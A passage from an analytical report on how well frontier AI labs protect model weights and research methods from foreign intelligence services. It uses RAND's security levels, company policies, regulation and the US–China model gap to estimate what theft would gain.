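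Attackers don't need the best model either. Joyce says they have found flaws with less capable models by adding software that guides the model through the work. A lab's lead over its rivals therefore protects it less than the gap in test scores might suggest. Joyce thinks attackers "may have the initiative in the short term", even though defenders will use AI to make software safer. In an August 2026 open letter, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window" to prepare, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

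For now, attackers probably have the advantage in breaking into a lab's systems. China could already break into well-defended companies before April 2026, so AI helps it mainly by making attacks cheaper and easier to run against many targets at once. AI may make a bigger difference for states that had few skilled hackers. Whether attackers who get in can reach the model weights, rather than just an employee's messages, depends more on how well the lab separates and monitors its systems than on how many flaws its software has.

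The labs' advantage also depends on whether they fix flaws before a hostile state can find them. If they get a new model six months before the state has a comparable one, they have six months to find and fix the flaws such a model could exploit. OpenAI's forum was still running faulty code about a year after the original developers had corrected it. A lab that takes that long to install fixes could still be vulnerable when the state gets its model, even if the lab's own model is better.

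## How lab security compares with what states can do

Whether a state that breaks into a lab can steal its model weights depends on the lab's defences and how much the state is willing to spend. The usual way to compare the two is with RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks attackers and defences on matching scales. The few outside estimates available place most labs at or below the third level of defence, which should stop organised criminals. An ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service is at the fourth level.

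### RAND's scales of attack and defence

A team led by Sella Nevo interviewed 32 experts for the study (its conclusion gives the number as 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had previously worked at one. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

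The team drew its 38 ways to steal weights from the interviews and published cases. It included a method if it found a real attack that had used it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The methods fall into nine groups: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, breaking the access control system, bypassing it, exploiting weaknesses peculiar to AI software, listening in on networks, entering buildings, tampering with suppliers' products, and recruiting people. Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device.

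Operational capacity (OC) describes the people, skill, time, money and existing access that a single attack can draw on. The experts estimated each attacker class's chance of success with each method on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). The team treated any score above 1 as feasible and assigned defence against that method to the matching security level. The table pairs the two scales, and its fourth column shows how many methods RAND judged feasible.

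| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Feasible methods, of 38 | Typical measures added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 10 | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 15 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
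| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but more access | 29 | Few people with access to weights, software that makes copying them hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 37 | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for some staff, four independent layers |
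| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 38 | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Nine of the methods are feasible only for states, although the study's text says eight. Some, such as an armed break-in or reading data from a machine's electromagnetic emissions, need force or special equipment. Others, such as placing a candidate in a job or gaining leverage over the whole company, need patience. Crime syndicates and insiders have a better than 80% chance of succeeding with only two methods, compared with nine for a standard state operation and 20 for a top-priority one.

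These figures overstate the danger to a well-defended lab, because the experts imagined an average technology company with SL1 defences. An attack also counts as a success if it only gets the attacker closer to the weights. But the figures may understate the danger from methods known only to intelligence services, and each score covers one operation, while a state can run many.

A system can meet the definition of SL4 or SL5 and still be vulnerable to some state operations. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. RAND says the leading countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. If a lab had a 90% chance of stopping each operation, and a state ran ten independent operations against it, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

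The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, but others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The scales therefore summarize informed opinion, and nobody has tested them by attacking labs at each level.

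### Where insiders fall on the scale

SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Protection against them starts at SL3. The study groups disgruntled researchers with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although some of the measures differ.

The claim that a lab is "protected against insiders" can be misleading. The insiders in OC3 have only their own access and skills. An employee working for a foreign service also has the service's help. The service can tell the employee which files matter, supply equipment, threaten relatives, or time a network attack to match what the employee is doing inside. That employee is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, which SL3 defences are not designed to stop.

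The experts gave a crime syndicate at most a 20% chance of placing its own candidate in a job at a technology company, compared with 40–60% for a standard state operation and more than 80% for a top-priority one. Their estimates differed less for bribery, which they thought was 60–80% likely to work for both a crime syndicate and a standard state operation.

### What the highest level would take

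In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The team thought off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the work, such as redesigning data centres, would take years.

Not every lab needs SL5 at all times. Nevo told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*) that even a government crash programme to build AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

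Running finished models securely now looks easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities for this that engineers could build today with proven technology. Users would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits might suit an emergency service or a defence ministry, but not researchers who change their code many times a day.

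The most detailed plan for those researchers is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who work with the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse it. It focuses on what takes longest to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

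The 2024 study dealt only with weights, but Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research, software, the data that goes into a model and the model's outputs. They intend SL5 mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research. Such a lab's most valuable model may be one that no customer uses, which would make it easier to cut off from the internet.

The draft puts all sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Inside it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed can run there. A hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to make copying the weights impractically slow, even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the attempt. Transfers above the limit require encrypted physical media.

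The rooms follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence. They are shielded against electromagnetic leaks and normally have no windows. Staff can't bring in phones or use wireless equipment, cameras or video calls. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. All fill in a private version of the form that applicants for US security clearances complete, and those at the top two levels also have interviews. Staff are rechecked every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions that apply after they leave.

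Thiergart and colleagues don't claim that this would be enough. They leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. They note that there is no reliable way to find malicious content that a skilled attacker has hidden in training data. Their draft would also let a company's own security officer certify its secure rooms, and they ask whether that gives much assurance.

The chips are another obstacle. In 2024 the experts strongly agreed that labs should adopt confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips still fell short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for some of the protection, and commercial designs aren't built to withstand physical attacks. Labs have to ask chipmakers for better features years before they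 need them.

### What it would cost in working speed

Nobody has published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow a lab. Aschenbrenner's 10% was an assumption, and the draft standard gives no estimate. The standard's rules would slow researchers by preventing them from writing and running code interactively on a machine that holds the weights. They would have to submit each change and wait for it to be tested and signed. A training run spread over several sites might need couriers to carry data between them every day, or might not be feasible.

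The limit on outgoing data would affect research less than it would affect sales. Suppose that a model's weights take up two terabytes and the lab wants a theft through the enclave's outgoing connection to take at least five years. The limit would have to be

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 12.7 kilobytes a second.

That is about 2,100 words of uncompressed text a second, or 180 million words a day. It would be enough to give 3,000 researchers 60,000 words each a day, but only about 360,000 customers could get 500 words each, and the leading chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. AI agents doing research could also use up the allowance quickly, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. A lab that sold access to its best model would have to accept a much looser limit or keep the copies that customers use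 outside the enclave, where a thief could target them.

To limit the slowdown, the draft lets researchers and AI agents run unreviewed code in confined machines outside the enclaves, where less sensitive models can also stay. Its first author, Lisa Thiergart, had already rejected some government practices in *Security*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. Thiergart (2025) said that extreme compartmentalisation "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" and that US clearances took too long for the industry. She also doubted that the best engineers would move to a data centre in the desert.

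*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, concludes that the market won't produce SL5 because each extra layer of protection costs a company more than the last, while everyone shares the gain in national security. It also concludes that only a government can supply some of what SL5 needs, such as counterintelligence support and secure sites.

The plan to switch on SL5 within six months aims to postpone the cost until a model justifies it. This could work for weights, which can't leak before the model exists. It works less well for research methods, which a spy could steal years before the switch. A lab also might not recognise six months ahead that a model will be dangerous.

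### What the companies promise

All five companies have published safety policies that include promises about security. They revise these policies often, so the dates in the table matter. Each company decides for itself whether it has met its own standard.

| Company | Policy and promise | Attackers it covers | What it leaves out | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy: ASL-3 security standard, in use since May 2025 | Criminals, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately | State programmes that target Anthropic in particular; insiders with privileged access or a state behind them | Independent tests and reviews, which Anthropic commissions |
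| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025: layered controls for models with "high" capabilities | No class of attacker that it undertakes to stop | Any stated level of protection against states or insiders | Regular security audits, which OpenAI commissions |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025: recommends SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on what a model can do | OC2 for most dangerous abilities, OC3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, OC4 for models that automate it | Top-priority state operations at every level; insiders at SL2 | None that grades its security level |
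| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025: protection against hacking and exfiltration for high-risk models | No named class of attacker | Any stated level of protection against states or insiders | None that grades its security level |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025: security sufficient to stop theft by a "motivated non-state actor" | Criminals and other non-state attackers | States; it sets no separate standard for insiders | None that grades its security level |

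None of the five labs promised to withstand a top-priority operation by a capable state. Only Google DeepMind linked its goals to SL4, and only for models that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers. Even then, it described the levels as recommendations and said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Anthropic's standard is the most specific about attackers, which makes its gaps the easiest to see. Shortly before the standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed its definition of the insiders it must stop. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the new definition left out any employee with access to systems that process the weights. A foreign service would most like to recruit these employees. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the wider policy and cited RAND's judgement on SL5 as a reason why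 one company can't meet the highest standards alone.

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet define the stricter security required for models with "critical" capabilities, such as Astra, so whatever controls the company has adopted for Astra matter more than the framework.

### What the companies have done

Companies' descriptions of their measures are more informative than their promises, though outsiders can check few of the descriptions. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new standard comprised more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The two-person rule resembles an SL3 measure, and the data limit resembles an SL4 measure, which RAND says hardware should enforce. Some experts consulted in 2024 thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't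 work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. Anthropic's decision to adopt one is some evidence that a lab can use it without badly disrupting its work.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection, checked fingerprints at certain doors and blocked internet connections that staff had not approved. It also allowed only employees briefed on certain projects to discuss them. According to Constantin, the newspaper added in November 2026 that OpenAI's offices had private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different entry rules.

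Labs' security measures include Meta's closed building, OpenAI's hires from the CIA and FBI, and Anthropic's vetting and internal-risk teams. Most of these would appear in an SL3 plan, and a few in an SL4 plan. But a lab doesn't reach a level by adopting only some of its measures. RAND warns that extra strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A company could guard its weights with specialised hardware and still have them stolen because someone left a second copy on a less secure server.

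### What outsiders think

The best-known estimate of the labs' actual level is Thiergart's. In May 2025 she thought that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that perhaps a few had begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody states such things publicly. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force and talks to the labs' security staff, so she has better information than most outsiders, but her role also gives her a reason to want higher standards.

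Brianna Rosen's 2026 judgement that OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of SL3 is a little more pessimistic, but the two estimates are close enough to be compatible. They may share sources, so they shouldn't count as independent measurements.

No publicly known audit places any of the five companies on the scale from SL1 to SL5. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accountant checks whether a company follows its stated security controls. Business customers ask for these reports to check that a supplier handles their data properly. A company can pass without showing that it could resist 100 professionals working for a year.

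Actual break-ins provide another check. The three researchers who reached OpenAI's code in July 2026 carried out an OC2 operation, judging by time and headcount, although they were unusually skilled and had help from new AI models. Linwei Ding, an insider at Google with no known handler, belongs in OC3. Neither case involved model weights. A lab can protect its weights better than its code, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have a separate scale for algorithmic insights. But the cases suggest that OpenAI's code in 2026 and Google's technical documents in 2022 and 2023 had less protection than SL3 would require for weights.

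### What the law and the White House Accord require

No general US federal law sets a minimum level of security for labs. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but it lets each company choose the level of protection. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A lab would therefore probably not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied its model.

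European rules go somewhat further. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which requires them to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and to report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can still exclude top-priority state operations from the attacks they aim to stop.

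On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord covers all five companies in the table above.

The Accord had no dates until December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and hire an outside auditor to do the same, by 31 December 2026. There is no penalty for missing the deadline. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*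 (Open Magazine) reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

An audit of model safety may reveal little about espionage, because an auditor could examine whether a model deceives users or helps make weapons without testing whether someone could steal it. The quality of the auditors is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal's provisions for independent assessment and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules, but her question is fair.

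The Accord might still help indirectly against spies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees it, and he has access to intelligence warnings that the labs lack. The government could share these warnings with the companies' new safety teams, but the published deadlines don't require it to.

### How large the gap is

The labs are almost certainly below SL5. No company claims to have reached it, RAND's experts thought in 2024 that nobody could, and the group now working towards it is aiming for 2028 or 2029. The labs are probably below SL4 as well. Both outside estimates put most of them at SL3 or lower, and Anthropic's standard excludes state operations aimed specifically at the company.

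A lab that has just reached SL3 can expect to stop an attack by ten professionals with $1 million. A standard state operation has 100 people and $10 million. A top-priority one has 1,000 people and $1 billion, plus access the state has built up over decades. These are rough, order-of-magnitude figures, but the gap would remain even if any of them were off by a factor of two or three.

If the labs are at SL3, a state might need only a standard operation to steal from one, and the leading states can each run more than 100 of those a year. China could then target every American frontier lab several times without giving up much else. This weakens one defence of the labs' present position, that a state would have to make a lab a top priority to steal from it. That defence becomes important only once a lab reaches SL4.

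The gap could be smaller than it looks. Thiergart's estimate is 18 months old, and the labs have since hired experienced people and rebuilt parts of their offices. They may also have defences, or help from US agencies, that they sensibly don't describe in public. Some labs may already be fairly safe if the experts who thought SL3 measures were enough against any attacker are right.

The gap could also be larger, because the 2024 scores predate AI models that can turn a software flaw into a working attack within hours. The experts gave a lone professional a 20–40% chance of finding and using a zero-day, an estimate that is probably too low now. As attackers improve, a lab that keeps the same defences protects itself against fewer of them, even if it still meets every item on the SL3 list.

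A reasonable estimate is that security for model weights at the best-defended labs is one level short of stopping a standard state operation and two short of stopping a top-priority one. Protection for their code and research methods is probably further behind. The estimate for weights could be wrong by a level in either direction, because it rests mainly on two people's judgement and the companies' own descriptions. An authorised outside team could narrow the uncertainty considerably by attempting a theft with a budget close to that of a state operation. The auditors due by 31 December have no publicly stated duty to arrange such a test.

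## What a foreign service could learn, and how much it would help

A foreign intelligence service could use a stolen model as soon as it had copied the whole file and found computers to run it on. Stolen methods would help more slowly, because somebody has to train a new model with them, which takes many chips. Other secrets, such as an unpublished weakness in encryption, would be of little use to a Chinese AI company but could be extremely valuable to an intelligence service.

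### Weights and ideas compared

The table gives rough judgements, and individual secrets vary a good deal.

| Secret | How hard it is to take | How long it stays valuable | What a thief needs to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hard, if the lab limits outgoing data and guards every copy | Months, until other models catch up | Enough chips to run the model |
| A simple training method | Easy; one person can remember it | Weeks to years | Chips, data and engineers to train a new model |
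| A complete training system | Moderately hard; the code is small, but some of the know-how is in people's heads | Months to years | The same, plus time to adapt it to other hardware |
| Plans and government dealings | Easy for anyone who can listen to a meeting | Days to months, until the decision becomes public | Analysts who understand what they hear |
| A weakness in encryption | Easy for someone who knows it, though few people do | Until the affected systems change; longer for recorded messages | Mathematicians and possibly a lot of computing power |

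Weights are the only item here with a large file size. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, a thief needs about 22 hours to send the file. If the lab limits the connection to 1 megabit a second, sending it takes about 93 days.

The same limit barely protects ideas. A training system with 50,000 lines of code averaging 40 bytes each would take up 2 megabytes, and a one-page, 3,000-character description of a new method would take up about 3 kilobytes.

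| What the thief sends | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Training code | 2 megabytes | 0.2 seconds | 16 seconds |
| One-page description | 3 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.02 seconds |

Dario Amodei has described secrets that are a few lines of code. An employee can carry such a secret out of the building without sending anything.

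Thieves can partly get round the limit on weights too. Storing each number in half a byte would make the model slightly worse but cut the 93 days to about 46. A terabyte also fits on a memory card, so the limit is useless if someone can plug one in and walk out with it. Still, even a successful theft is worth less if it takes three months, because by then the lab may be close to releasing a better model.

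Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so two such servers could hold the trillion-parameter model and leave room for its working data. They could support a small team of hackers, but not a chatbot with millions of users. Limits on chip exports therefore offer little protection against an intelligence service that wants a stolen model for its own operations.

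Stolen methods have a different advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out in RAND's study of algorithmic insights that a thief can apply a good method to every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful. Anyone who had stolen the technique before its publication would not have obtained a model, but could have improved every language model they later trained.

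A secret method loses its value when something better replaces it or when others find it for themselves. Some methods become obvious once a product is on sale. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for building a comparable model. A spy who stole OpenAI's method on the day of the release would have gained about four months at most.

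### RAND's five levels for protecting insights

The RAND team held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended in person and ten contributed separately, and the team interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts judged whether each class of attacker could use each method of theft, and whether particular defences would help. The team turned these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared the two sets to find defences that were too weak or stricter than necessary. It also asked participants and attendees of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to comment on a draft.

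The resulting insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's scale for model weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures added | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that watches important devices and the network for intruders | Very small |
| ISL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; encrypted messaging; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
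| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with access lists; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Separate encryption for each compartment; soundproof rooms; travel rules; duty to report relationships; planted false information to trace leaks | Large |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-style clearance; all work at approved sites, possibly with living quarters; nobody in more than one top compartment | Security comes before keeping systems running |

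A lab can protect its weights and its insights at different security levels. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second because it thinks spies are more likely to want the weights.

No lab could keep ideas only on servers, as SL2 requires for weights, because researchers have to read them, discuss them and write them into code. RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of which come from its earlier study of weights. The six new ones are questioning staff in conversation, approaching former employees, watching or listening from outside the building, doing so from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model leaks what it knows. The recorder at OpenAI is an example of listening from inside.

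The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about human sources. A company's own AI tools are another risk, since a coding assistant that can read all the code may show employees work from compartments they aren't allowed to access.

RAND's main answer to all this is compartmentalisation, but the strictest rules would stop AI researchers from combining ideas from several areas, which they often need to do. Specialists in ordinary computer security doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential. People who have worked for spy agencies know more about what such agencies can do, but they may overestimate how often anyone would use those abilities against a company.

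The panel was small, and RAND lists only one participant with expertise in AI research. This limited expertise matters more for judging which ideas are worth protecting than for judging whether a room needs soundproofing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let the labs judge which ideas to protect and do not estimate the damage that any particular theft would cause.

### Would theft erase the American lead?

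Estimates of the lead depend on how people measure it. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and tracks how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. Since 2023 the delay has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

More recent figures are similar. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), published in November, suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

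Other reports make the gap seem small. Caixin Global (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives about 3%. These figures compare test scores, and a few points can take months of work to gain, especially when both models are already near the top of the scale. The difference can be very large on harder tests. In a UK–US study of hacking ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

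A lag of four to nine months seems a fair summary for publicly released models, but it doesn't include anything that developers in either country are holding back.

RAND's figures make it possible to estimate how much of that lag stolen methods could remove. On top of the roughly threefold yearly gain from better methods, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together they have raised "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better methods, about 15-fold a year. Suppose that Chinese developers are seven months behind in both methods and computing power. They then trail in effective compute by a factor of

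15^(7/12) ≈ 4.9.

A spy who delivered every American method would remove the part of the gap that comes from methods, a factor of 3^(7/12), or about 1.9. The shortage of computing power would still leave a gap of a factor of 5^(7/12), or about 2.6. At 15-fold growth a year, the theft would therefore cut the lag from seven months to a little over four, and only after Chinese developers had trained new models using the stolen methods.

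This estimate assumes that Chinese developers are equally far behind in methods and computing power. Stolen methods would help them less if they mainly lack chips, but could remove most of the lag if they have nearly enough. Some evidence suggests that chips are the main problem. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Buyers would have little reason to turn to smugglers if they could easily get enough chips at home.

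DeepSeek shows that good methods can make up for a large shortfall in computing power and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that two of its models matched leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run of one model. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, so someone who stole its methods but had no large data centre could not have done the same.

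By this calculation, stolen methods would be worth far less than the hundredfold increase in computing power that Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates for four years of secrets. His estimate would hold for a thief who could not otherwise have learned any of those secrets, but developers who are only seven months behind must already have discovered or picked up most of them. At his own rate of progress, the remaining seven months are worth a factor of about two, or about 3.5 if the labs' unreleased work is another six months ahead. The higher figure is close to his estimate of what export controls cost Chinese labs, so stolen methods could cancel much of the effect of those controls.

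Stolen weights could close the gap faster, but only until the lab released its next model. The thief would then have to steal again. The main exception is a model that can do AI research by itself, the kind Aschenbrenner most feared losing. Even then, the thief would need enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas.

### How knowledge leaves without a spy

Any estimate of how much theft helps Chinese developers has to account for what they can get without it. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capability into what it could produce alone and what it gets from the United States. The American part includes knowledge gained through espionage, but also smuggled chips, distillation, training exercises that Chinese labs buy, help from American models in daily work, and knowledge from returning staff.

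Researchers have published some of the most valuable ideas. RAND cites the transformer and learning from human feedback, both published in 2017, as examples of insights that would have been worth stealing. The labs now publish much less about how they build their best models. Chinese companies publish a good deal, so American developers also learn from them.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its whole architecture, though not necessarily how its makers prepared the data or trained it. People who change jobs take that knowledge with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who leaves is not allowed to take documents or disclose trade secrets, but can use general skill and experience, including a sense of which approaches aren't worth trying. It is hard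 to tell experience from a trade secret, and even harder to enforce the distinction once someone has moved abroad.

Distillation is the route that currently worries the labs most. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the developer can train on that too, and Townsend describes the aim as capturing both. Distillation usually breaks the provider's terms of use, but its legal status is less clear than that of copying secret files.

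A limit on outgoing data can't easily stop distillation, because the lab sells the model's answers and sends them out itself. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns it attributed to three Chinese companies. If each answer had 4,000 characters, they would total about 64 gigabytes, or a sixteenth of the terabyte file in the earlier example.

A developer can't distill a model until it is released, and then needs time to collect the model's answers and train on them. Distillation therefore helps a follower stay close behind, but a follower that relies on it will find it hard to overtake. The distilled model also tends to do worse on problems unlike those in the collected answers. tilmanr and Schaeffer still think distillation deserves particular attention, because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and the labs could do more to prevent it.

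They argue that China's current lag matters less than the lag that would remain if American companies slowed down to make their models safer. China would then have fewer new American advances to copy, and its progress would depend more on its own chips and researchers. A theft just before such a slowdown could do more harm than one today, because the stolen model would remain among the most capable for longer.

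### What the remaining gap says about spies

Chinese models are not as good as American ones, but this is only limited evidence against deep penetration of the labs, such as the "nightly downloads" of code that Marc Andreessen assumed Chinese agents were sending home. With growth of 15-fold a year, a fivefold shortage of computing power is enough to cause a seven-month lag even if both countries use identical methods. The current gap is therefore compatible with the theft of nearly every method as well as with no theft at all, and nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be without spies.

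The gap between Chinese and American models is better evidence about whether model weights have been stolen. A Chinese company with a current copy of the best American model would have no reason to offer customers a model months behind it, except to hide the theft.

Judging by their distillation campaigns, the three companies that Anthropic accused probably had no stolen copy of the Claude models they were querying. Operating about 24,000 fraudulent accounts is a laborious way to learn from a model, and a company with the weights could query its own copy as often as it liked. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese developers may fall further behind. If that is right, they depend on access that the labs can cut off, which is hard to reconcile with a steady supply of stolen weights.

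Someone who believes the labs are penetrated can reply that companies are the wrong place to look for evidence. An intelligence service might keep what it steals to itself, because a company's engineers may talk or change jobs, and the victim could inspect any open-weight model built on stolen work. The service could also have files it can't yet use, such as a training recipe that needs more chips than its country has.

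The Soviet atomic bomb project shows that a state can use stolen research without making the source obvious. During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence gave its reports on the American bomb project to the physicist Igor Kurchatov. He used them to direct his colleagues, most of whom did not know where the ideas came from. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the historian David Holloway concluded that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. Even extremely successful spying may therefore save only two or three years on a much longer project. A shortage of uranium limited the Soviet project's pace, much as a shortage of chips may limit China's AI development now.

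If China has an agent inside a lab but leaves the stolen secrets unused, the theft might have no visible results, but it also wouldn't help China build better models. Theft can erase the American lead only if the secrets reach people who train models, and the more widely those people use them, the more visible the results should become. A service that uses the secrets only for its own spying would not produce this evidence.

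### What a spy agency would want for itself

The National Security Agency (NSA) says foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" AI companies, according to Lotz (2026), *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. This is an official claim that attempts are under way, not that any has succeeded. The services may be seeking more than AI models.

A lab's dealings with its own government are an obvious target. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A foreign service that could read the correspondence about those reviews would learn what the strongest American models can do and which abilities worry US officials. It would also learn the names of the people involved, whom it could approach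 next.

Labs also store what their customers type. Officials and company lawyers may describe a problem to a chatbot more frankly than they would in an email. Those conversations would have limited use for training a rival model, but they could help a foreign service find people to recruit or blackmail. Saudi Arabia's agents at Twitter sought information about users rather than the company's technology.

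The clearest recent example of a secret worth more to a spy agency than to a competitor is a set of weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

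In July, by contrast, Anthropic openly described its attacks on HAWK and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Publishing them gave an attacker little because neither affected a system in use, whereas the later findings concern encryption that people rely on now.

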